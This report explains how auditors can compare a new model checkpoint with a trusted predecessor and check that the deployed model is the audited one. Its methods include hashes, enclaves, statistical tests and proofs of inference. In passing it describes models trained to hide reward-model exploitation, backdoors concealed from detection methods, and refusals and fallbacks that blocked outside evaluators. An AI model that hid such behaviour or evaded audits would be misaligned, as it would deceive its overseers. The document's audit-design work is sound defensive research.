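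This argument makes a stronger case against relying on outputs than for relying on internals. A classifier may find nothing simply because it is a poor classifier, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to scale a thorough analysis of a model's workings to large models. In the previous section, a crosscoder at best accounted for part of the change between two small models.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditors in a game. They trained a model to exploit the biases of the reward model, the automated grader used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team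 that could only query the model through an API (an interface for programs) did not.

The outcome fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence. Weights and training data were also provided together in the game, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The technique of making a model write the user's next message comes from the same research. With an auxiliary model writing the prompts, it became one of the three best tools in *AuditBench*, so a team limited to outputs might do better today. The teams also had only one model to examine and no trusted predecessor to compare it with.

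### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit using only what an auditor could see. They varied the probes' depth of access to the model, number of queries, and size to measure what each resource contributes. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor could trade one resource for another, for instance by accepting less access in return for more queries.

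Goyal and colleagues first trained 1,650 small classifiers and had the probe estimate how differently each one treats two groups of people on average. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap between the groups is defined by the classifier's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to calculate two averages.

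They scored the other two tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a lie, than to a randomly chosen negative one, such as an honest reply. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{lie} > s_{honest}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{lie} = s_{honest})$$

If a probe scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies at 0.5 and 0.1, there are four ways to pair a lie with an honest reply. The lie scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

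The second task was to catch a developer who substitutes answers. The auditor sends one input, and the developer returns the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Across 1,500 small classifiers, probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With every layer visible, the average was still only about 0.69. Going beyond about 100 queries per classifier brought little improvement.

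For the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Giving the probes access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

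| Average AUROC for lie detection | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped more than a 30-fold increase in transcripts. These are averages, and the models differed widely. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the AUROC with 3,000 transcripts.

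The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Access to the hidden layers made results on that kind of lie slightly worse. For probes with such access, using more transcripts also usually made results on the unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes overfitted to the lies they were trained on. The probes may have learned partly to detect the hidden instruction to deceive, which leaves traces in the activations but would be absent when a model lies for other reasons.

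### How much of this applies to R and N

None of the three tasks compares two checkpoints. Comparison with a trusted predecessor could make outputs more useful, as it did for Google DeepMind's agent, or internals more useful, as in the activation comparisons. We therefore can't use the gain of 0.13 from one hidden layer to predict how much the same layer would add to a comparison of R and N.

The classifiers in the first two tasks are also tiny. With five inputs and three small hidden layers, each has fewer than a thousand weights, while N has a trillion. The result for substituted answers depends heavily on the outputs being a bare yes or no, which reveals almost nothing about the question. A language model's reply reveals far more, so an auditor who asked about tax law would notice a reply to an unrelated question. The auditor would find it harder to notice if the developer secretly used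 R to answer questions meant for N, since the two may write very similar replies. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether an auditor can identify which model is answering.

The lie-detection task uses real language models, but its output-only probes received only a compressed count of the tokens in the question and reply, without word order, and could not ask follow-up questions. An auditor who knew whether the statements were true could probably have spotted most of the lies in the training examples. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources, so 0.90 may not be the highest score achievable from outputs alone.

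The broader pattern is more likely to carry over. An auditor with plenty of queries can test a claim about outputs fairly well from the outputs alone, but internals matter more when the claim is about how the model arrived at them. The drop on unfamiliar lies also matters, because an auditor who trains a detector on R's known faults and then runs it on N is hoping that it will recognise a fault that R never had.

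### Which claims outputs can support

If N consistently helps with a request that R refuses, outputs are enough to show that the behaviour has changed. The auditor doesn't need to know why, and anyone with access to both models can check this. Outputs can also support a claim about the size of a change, for example that N refuses medical questions twice as often as R on a given set of prompts. With enough prompts, an auditor can also say that a particular behaviour has not become noticeably more common, but only for prompts like those in the sample.

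No number of matching answers can establish that N has no new internal mechanism. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and a mechanism that activates only on a secret phrase leaves ordinary answers unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to stay close to the original on prompts without the trigger. This training pushed the words that reveal the backdoor far down the results of methods that compare output probabilities or activations, but hardly affected their best method for comparing weights.

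Access to internals doesn't settle the matter either. Petrowitsch and colleagues could hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods by rearranging the model's hidden units, though this didn't affect the output and activation methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that finding a feature only in N doesn't show that N uses it or that R had nothing equivalent. Even with full access, auditors could report only that they had found no new mechanisms with the methods they used, not that there are none.

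A developer that had compared only the models' outputs could arguably still meet the EU Code's condition on known differences in good faith, even if N contained a mechanism that would have shown up in the activations.

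## When two checkpoints count as the same model

A finding about N is useful only if it also holds for the model people use. The developer will say the two are the same model, which can mean three different things.

Two checkpoints have identical files if every bit matches. They perform the same computation if they produce the same numbers from the same input, apart from rounding. Their behaviour is indistinguishable on a stated set of inputs if nobody could tell from the answers which checkpoint produced them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, calls a match in behaviour "distributional identity" and a match in name alone "nominal identity".

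Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order on another chip, or even on the next run. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

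*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured these differences by running the same models on four kinds of Nvidia processor and comparing the results of every operation. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the results typically differed by between 0.000001 and 0.00001. The researchers set a tolerance for each operation at three times the largest differences they had seen. Honest runs never exceeded these tolerances. The researchers also tried to cheat by altering intermediate values within the tolerances to make the model choose a different token, and never succeeded. "The same apart from rounding" can therefore be a strict test, although these experiments used 32-bit arithmetic. N's 16-bit numbers round more coarsely, so N would need its own tolerances.

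Whether two checkpoints count as the same model depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. The auditor needs identical files to say that R is the exact checkpoint that passed an earlier assessment, or to reproduce an earlier result from subtracting R's weights from N's. A finding about N's internals, such as the absence of a new feature for deception, applies to the deployed model if that model performs the same computation. If the finding is only that N refuses a set of 1,000 dangerous requests as often as R, matching behaviour on those requests is enough.

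### How a hash commitment works

Auditors can use a hash function to check whether two files are identical without seeing them. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint. Anyone with the file can compute the same fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one.

Developers could hash N's whole 2-terabyte checkpoint in one go, but they would then have to reveal all of it to prove anything about a part. A Merkle tree avoids this. Yao and colleagues put the model's tensors (its blocks of weights) in alphabetical order by name and hash each one together with its number format, shape and memory layout. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training runs, also puts each piece's position number i into its hash, which fixes where the piece belongs:

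$$h_i = H(i \,\|\, X_i)$$

Here X_i is the piece of data, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of data end to end. The developer then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, which is called the root. With four tensors:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1 \| h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \| h_4)\big)$$

The developer publishes the root and keeps the weights. Later it can give an auditor either the whole checkpoint or just the third tensor with h₄ and the combined hash of the first two. In both cases, the auditor can compute the root and compare it with the published one. *PoGO* (2025), another scheme of this kind, suggests pieces of about 10 megabytes. N would have 200,000 such pieces, and the proof for each would consist of 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

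Changing one bit of the third tensor gives h₃ a completely different value, which changes the hash of the pair and then the root. A trivial change, such as saving the same numbers in a different memory layout, also changes the root. So a mismatch shows that the files differ, but not by how much or why. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't reveal whether somebody cheated or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. He wants both sides to agree on an investigation procedure beforehand.

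If the developer reveals the hashes of all the tensors in R and N, an auditor can also see which tensors N's post-training left unchanged. A competitor could see that too, so the developer may prefer to show the full list only to the auditor.

A matching hash doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether the model is safe, and a developer could even commit to a file of random numbers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a model's answers against committed weights, but it assumes that the commitment was correct.

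A digital signature also identifies the publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of hashes for the weights, configuration, tokeniser and other files. Google (2025) recommends recording such signatures in a public log, so that a publisher can't secretly give different users different versions. In an earlier description of the approach, Google (2023) conceded that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model. These tools work best for models that people download, because the user has files to hash. N's users only have an interface, so they need other evidence that the committed model is the one answering, such as attestation by the hardware or checks on the answers themselves.

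### Hard cases

Suppose the developer saves memory by serving N with 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. This is called quantisation, and it shrinks the checkpoint from 2 terabytes to about 0.5. The files and the computation are both different, because the changes are usually far larger than rounding differences between processors. The model may behave almost the same, but somebody has to test that. If the conversion always gives the same result, an auditor with the 16-bit files can repeat it and compare the hashes. A match proves that the 4-bit model came from N, but it doesn't prove that findings about N's internals still hold for the 4-bit model.

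Outsiders often don't know the precision of the model they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to their models. Only one host, Together AI, published the precision of individual models. It served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while another host, Groq, offered the same model without stating the precision.

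A low-rank adapter is a small add-on that changes what a model does without changing its original files. For a weight matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Training them can still give the model a new behaviour, possibly a dangerous one, without changing the hash of the base weights. If the developer then merges the adapter into the weights, the hash changes, even though the merged model performs the same computation as the base model with the adapter attached, apart from rounding. An auditor who relied on the hash of the weights would be wrong in both cases.

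A new system prompt, which is the text a developer places before the user's message, changes the tokens N receives, so users may get different answers. N's weights stay the same, and so does the computation for any given tokens. If N contains a backdoor and the new prompt happens to include its trigger, the hidden behaviour will appear even though the weights haven't changed. Users may not know the extra text is there. *Forty Questions* (2026) found from billed token counts that some models available through the marketplace OpenRouter received text that the caller hadn't sent. Filters can also change the service people get from the same model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI models with a default content filter that is absent from OpenAI's own interface.

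A router can send some requests to another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes certain requests to an older Opus model when a safeguard is triggered. Fable's weights don't produce those answers, so an audit of Fable alone doesn't cover them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's description of the first version of another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier AI. It used hidden measures that included altering the prompt and adding steering vectors to the model's activations. Anthropic withdrew these measures within 48 hours, after protests. While they were in place, the affected requests could have gone through a different computation even though the weight files were the same.

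A product name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Abraham and Bucknall show from DeepSeek's release notes that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that Together AI's "DeepSeek-V3" had been running on the newer V3-0324 weights since March 2025. *Forty Questions* found an OpenRouter offering called Llama 4 Maverick whose answers and token counts matched Google's Gemma 4. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts, and the offering later disappeared from OpenRouter.

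Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the underlying model stays constant as long as its model ID exists, though this promise excludes the convenience names for some older models. As worded, the promise also doesn't cover the safeguards around the model. The change log in Anthropic's revised system card for Fable 5 shows that those safeguards changed after release.

Lastly, a developer may test a version without the public safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. For the previous generation, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. This inference is reasonable if the two differ only in the filters around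 the model, but it would be much weaker if "without safeguards" meant a checkpoint that had skipped part of its safety training, since that checkpoint would have different weights.

Sometimes a published result doesn't belong to any single version. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic evaluated the final release of Claude Opus 4.7, but that some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but an auditor comparing R and N can't treat it as N's score.

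### What to identify besides the weights

Identifying the system an audit covered requires a record of everything that can change N's answers without changing the hash of its weights. Cankaya lists what determines the exact computation: the type of hardware, the weights in their deployed format, the way the model is split across processors, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. He argues that an auditor with this information could reproduce the original numbers exactly, with no tolerance for rounding, and he has demonstrated this in software for a model with 4 billion weights. The record also needs to cover the parts of the service around the model that can change its answers.

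| What to identify | A change that the hash of the stored weights would miss | Findings it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser and chat template | The same sentence reaches the model as different tokens | Internals and behaviour |
| Configuration | The model uses fewer of its specialised subnetworks for each token | Internals and behaviour |
| Adapters and steering vectors | The server adds a new behaviour when it loads or runs the model | Internals and behaviour |
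| Numerical precision | The server converts 16-bit weights to 8 bits on loading | Internals and behaviour |
| Serving code and hardware | An update replaces an exact calculation with a faster approximation | Internals and behaviour |
| System prompt, tools and retrieved documents | The model receives new instructions or can now search the web | Mainly behaviour |
| Filters | The service stops blocking a type of request | Behaviour |
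| Routing rules | Another model answers some of the requests | Everything, for those requests |

The developer can hash most of these items and combine the hashes into a single identity for the whole system. Routing is harder to handle because two users may reach different models at the same moment, so each answer needs to include the identity of the model that wrote it. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that reported routing in its API responses. None of the seven developers that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

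### When an audit result carries over

Several proposals would give every deployed version an identity that outsiders can look up. For a possible treaty between rival states, Cankaya suggests that developers commit all checkpoints and the software around them to an independent body, and that only systems on an approved list be deployed. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is not an adopted standard, would have developers sign both full-precision and quantised weights and attach signed information about the model to every output.

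The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. The large developers do less. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its interface offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the report that connects the two sets of names. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to verify that an answer came from the version in the safety report.

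The obvious objection to requiring a new audit after every change is that commercial models change too often. If a developer makes one change a week and each audit takes 20 business days, a year's changes would need 1,040 business days of auditing, or about four years of work. Developers might also put off useful repairs. Anthropic removed its hidden safeguards within 48 hours, which it could hardly have done if it had needed a new audit first.

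But a new identity doesn't have to cancel the old audit. It only records that something has changed, and the auditor can decide in advance which changes matter. For each conclusion, the auditor would state which components it depends on and what kind of sameness it needs. The following rule would then decide whether the conclusion carries over:

1. If none of those components has changed, the conclusion stands.
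2. If one has changed but the computation should be the same, as with new hardware, the developer shows that the numbers still agree within the tolerance set at the audit, on inputs the auditor chooses.
3. If the computation or the text around the user's message has changed, conclusions about behaviour stand only if the auditor repeats the tests and gets similar results.
4. If the computation has changed, conclusions about internals lapse until the auditor has compared the new version with the last audited one.

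Under this rule, if the system prompt changed, the auditor would have to repeat only the refusal tests. A crosscoder comparison of R and N would still be valid for the texts it used. If the model switched to 4-bit weights, the auditor would have to repeat the analysis of internals too, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar division. A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or router would require only disclosure within a fixed time. They want these triggers to replace terms like "material change", which current rules seldom tie to a measurable threshold. Their numbers are illustrative. They also admit that developers could tune a system to pass known tests while it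 drifts elsewhere, so they suggest rotating the tests or keeping some secret.

The auditor should compare each new version with the last one audited, not with the version just before it. Suppose N refused 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests at the audit. Two random samples of that size can easily differ by a percentage point by chance, so a fall of half a point would look like random variation. After ten updates with a fall of half a point each, N would refuse only 93%, even though every version had looked the same as the one before.

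## Checking that the deployed model is the audited one

The developer can publish a hash of N's weights, but people who use N through an interface receive only text. As Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026), they can't tell which model wrote it, whether the company compressed the weights more than it advertised, or whether the server cut the answer short.

The deployed system can also differ from the audited model by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the server from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites a comparison of companies that host the open model Kimi K2. At some of them, the model's tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. An accurate audit of the intended model would have described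 these services poorly.

An auditor can check that the deployed model is the audited one by testing the public interface, recomputing some of the answers, relying on a signed statement from the hardware, or asking for a mathematical proof. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears to be technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Feasibility varies a lot by method.

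### Testing through the public interface

The easiest check requires only an ordinary account. During the audit, the auditor sends N a set of prompts and keeps the answers. Later, the auditor sends the same prompts to the public service and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. Language models normally pick tokens partly at random, so the answers will rarely match word for word and the auditor has to compare the two sets statistically.

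Karvonen and colleagues describe one such method, model equality testing. It scores the similarity of pairs of answers, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If x and x′ are answers from the audited model, y and y′ are answers from the public service, and k is the similarity score, the gap between the two models is:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

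E stands for the average over pairs, and MMD for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If the audited model always answers "Paris", and the public service answers "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half, the gap is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. For two identical models, the gap would be zero, apart from chance variation in the sample.

Another test takes one answer per prompt from the public service and typically 100 from a copy of the reference model, then checks how highly the reference model would have ranked the service's tokens. It needs the reference model's logits, so the auditor would need grey-box access to the audited N. Both tests also depend on which model produced the first set of answers. If the developer had already swapped the model when the auditor collected them, the two sets will match, which shows only that the swapped model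 is still in use.

*Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how many queries such tests need. The researchers tried to detect fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The choice of prompts mattered more than the kind of change. A server that switched between models could defeat tests made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed test exposed it. One backdoored version passed with every ordinary set of prompts. Testers who knew about the trigger needed only one query to detect it, but N's auditor wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers conclude that no statistical test alone can rule out that a provider switched models during an audit.

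Even when a service switches models openly, professional testers can have trouble telling which model they are getting. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because of its refusals and its fallback to an older model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

### How many queries are enough

Suppose the developer sends a random 1% of N's requests to R because it has spare servers running R. Suppose also that a test query answered by R exposes the swap half the time, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Each query then has a 0.5% chance of revealing the swap. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, the number of queries n must satisfy:

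$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^n \geq 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 597.6$$

The auditor needs only 598 queries, but that number depends heavily on the assumptions. If the test raised a false alarm on one honest answer in 1,000, then 598 queries to an honest service would have a 45% chance of producing at least one. The auditor could then no longer treat a single alarm as proof, and would need more queries to tell whether there were more alarms than chance would produce.

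The 598-query figure also assumes that the swaps are random. If the developer uses R only at the busiest hour, or only for questions about chip design, 598 queries about other subjects on a quiet morning will miss the swaps. Fable's fallback depended on the prompt's subject, so a random sample of everyday questions would have given a misleading picture of what specialists were getting.

The bigger problem is that the developer may recognise the test queries and send them all to N. It could recognise them because they come from a known account, repeat the same prompt many times, or resemble a published benchmark. The table shows how the calculation changes if the developer recognises some of them.

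| Share of test queries the developer recognises | Chance of detection with 598 queries | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 598 |
| 50% | 78% | 1,197 |
| 90% | 26% | 5,990 |
| 99% | 3% | 59,914 |
| 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

An auditor can disguise test queries by sending them from ordinary accounts, spreading them over weeks and basing them on the kinds of questions real users ask. This should help, but the auditor can't measure how well the disguise works, so they don't know which row of the table applies.

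### Recomputing a sample of logged answers

Auditors can avoid the problem by checking answers that the service has already given to real users. The developer logs every request and answer, publishes a hash commitment to the log, and only then learns which entries the auditor has picked, when it is too late to send those requests to N. The auditor runs the committed weights on the chosen requests and checks whether they produce the logged answers. If this check always caught an answer from R and never raised a false alarm, testing 299 random entries would give a 95% chance of catching a swap that affects 1% of requests.

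This takes less computing than producing the answers did, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Karvonen and colleagues say that processing a finished text is often three to five times faster.

Rounding differences can change a model's text, so a provider that is honestly running the audited model may still return different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on one prompt, always taking the most likely token, produced 80 different answers. In models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, the choice of subnetworks can also depend on other users' requests at the same moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which compares results under 12 runtime configurations, points out that users often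 have no control over the hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small differences of this kind. Most serving software picks a token by adding a random number to each candidate's logit and taking the highest total. A single starting value, the seed, determines all the random numbers. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore work out which token N should have picked, and measure how far the logged token falls short of it:

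$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here ℓ is a token's logit, g is its random number, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the random number counts. t̂ is the auditor's own choice of token, and t* is the token in the log. Suppose T is 1 and the auditor's copy of N gives "bread" a total of 4.6 + 0.7 = 5.3 and "cake" a total of 5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2. If the log has "cake", the difference is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the log has "table", with a total of 1.4, the difference is 3.9, which is hard to explain by rounding. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

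In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999). It also detected wrong seeds and changed temperatures, although for one model a small temperature change was harder to detect when the honest runs came from two types of processor.

These tests used faulty set-ups of a single model. Answers from R would probably be easier to detect, because a round of post-training should change the probabilities more than a slight loss of precision does. A copy of N with a backdoor could be much harder to detect, since it might match N on every logged request that lacks the trigger.

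In other methods, the server saves a fingerprint of the activations while it generates the answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) saves the 128 largest activations once every 32 tokens, so for a model with a width of 4,096, it stores 128 numbers instead of 131,072. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens.

Such fingerprints show only that N could have processed the text, not that N generated it. The developer could generate the answer with R, run N over the finished text and save N's activations, and the fingerprint would still match perfectly. Token-DiFR avoids this problem because it checks the choice of each token, as long as the developer can't pick a seed afterwards that fits the text.

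If servers gave exactly the same numbers every time, auditors wouldn't need statistics. *Vosti* (2026) presents a serving system that produces bit-for-bit identical logits for the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state, however the server groups its requests. The paper reports a speed comparable to ordinary systems when most of the work is generating text. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text in the usual way, then checks the result and redoes any part that doesn't match. The paper suggests switching this on only for tasks that need it, such as auditing, but that would defeat the purpose here because it would reveal in advance which answers were going to be checked.

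Recomputation also depends on a complete log. The developer could leave out the requests that R answered. An auditor can send some requests from ordinary accounts and look for them in the log, but the developer may again recognise the auditor. Users could look up their own conversations instead, and the developer would find these checks harder to predict. Whoever does the recomputing also needs N's weights and people's private conversations, which the developer has strong reasons not to show anyone.

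### Attesting the weights that a server loads

An enclave can provide evidence while the model is running. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software inside and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user's software can check this signed report before sending a prompt.

The enclave's attestation report doesn't normally cover the weights, because the server loads them from disk after the enclave has started. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models in enclaves, solves this by putting the root of a Merkle tree of the weights into the start-up settings, which the report does cover. dm-verity, a part of Linux, then checks each 4-kilobyte block against that root as the server reads it. If even one bit has changed, the server gets an error instead of the data.

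For an open model, anyone can compute the root and compare. The developer of a private model can build the disk image itself, encrypt it, and give the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation. Users then know that they are getting the same model every time, but not which model it is. An auditor who has N's files can show which model it is by building the same image and publishing the root.

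Tinfoil tested its system on models of up to 554 gigabytes. Preparing the largest took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and the hash tree added about 0.8% to its size. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks, but the model then ran at full speed. If preparation time grows in proportion to size, preparing N's 2 terabytes would take about 48 minutes and would only have to be done once. These are the company's own measurements, but the overhead is so low that even a large error wouldn't matter much.

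Trust is the harder part. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, has physical possession of the machine, so the method relies on the processor being secure against its own operator. Someone also has to read the enclave's code, since the report shows only which program is running. If that program attaches an adapter to N or forwards some requests to R, the report will still be valid. Users have to check the report too, or the developer could run the audited model in an enclave for auditors and serve everyone else something different.

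There are other reasons to audit the serving software. In *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Forethought cites the hidden degradation of Fable's answers as a reason for developers to take guarantees about the running service as seriously as their published specifications for model behavior. That kind of hidden steering happens in the serving software, and an attested server would have to identify that software.

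Frontier developers are working on the hardware side of this problem, though mainly to protect confidential information. Anthropic presents the tools in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* as a way to protect its weights and users' data, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes a GPU enclave for running outside evaluations. Letting the public check which weights produce a model's responses would be a further step.

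### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on secure hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to N's weights and later returns an answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

It may seem odd that checking a computation can take less work than repeating it, but there is an old trick that does this for matrix multiplication. To check that AB = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether:

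$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If C is wrong and the random numbers come from a large enough range, the two sides almost certainly differ. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, computing AB in the ordinary way takes about 550 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 200 million. Proof systems use related random checks on the many matrix multiplications in a language model. Other steps, such as softmax, don't reduce to multiplication and addition, so the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

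The largest model with published results appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. The results come from FlashProve, a research prototype for provable inference that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

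That is a big improvement in a short time. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which relays Anthropic's technical report, reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Another company, Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model but hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks alpha results.

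Solberg's system, Sable, handles smaller models but longer texts.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one processor | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second for a text of 4,096 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
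| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core |
| What it covers | One token by default, or every token under a looser rule | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The current version of Sable cannot be used for N, as the last row shows. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends this version for open models.

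Proving an answer costs 72 times as much as running the model, so the developer can't prove every answer, but it can prove a random sample. For 299 logged answers of 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve would have to process about 306,000 tokens, which would take one H100 roughly 46 minutes. Checking the proofs would take about another 85 minutes on 24 processor threads. N has more weights than Maverick and would probably take longer, but a frontier developer could afford even 100 times as much work, so price isn't what prevents spot checks.

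A more serious obstacle is that these proofs cover an integer version of the model, because cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers while ordinary models use rounded fractions. FlashProve's integer version of Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout if the disagreements were independent. This is consistent with Ticong's report, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

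The developer would thus have to serve the integer version to the public. Users might not notice much difference, since Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although its version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original's first choice at only 86.3% of positions. But an auditor who had studied the internals of the 16-bit N would have studied a different computation. The simplest solution is to audit the integer version.

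FlashProve can also check replies under a looser rule that tolerates some departures from the model's first choice. How much this proves depends on how much departure the rule allows, and Ticong points out that passing doesn't establish how the text was produced. If the rule is loose enough, a reply from R might pass as N's, since the two models are closely related. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if the server cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

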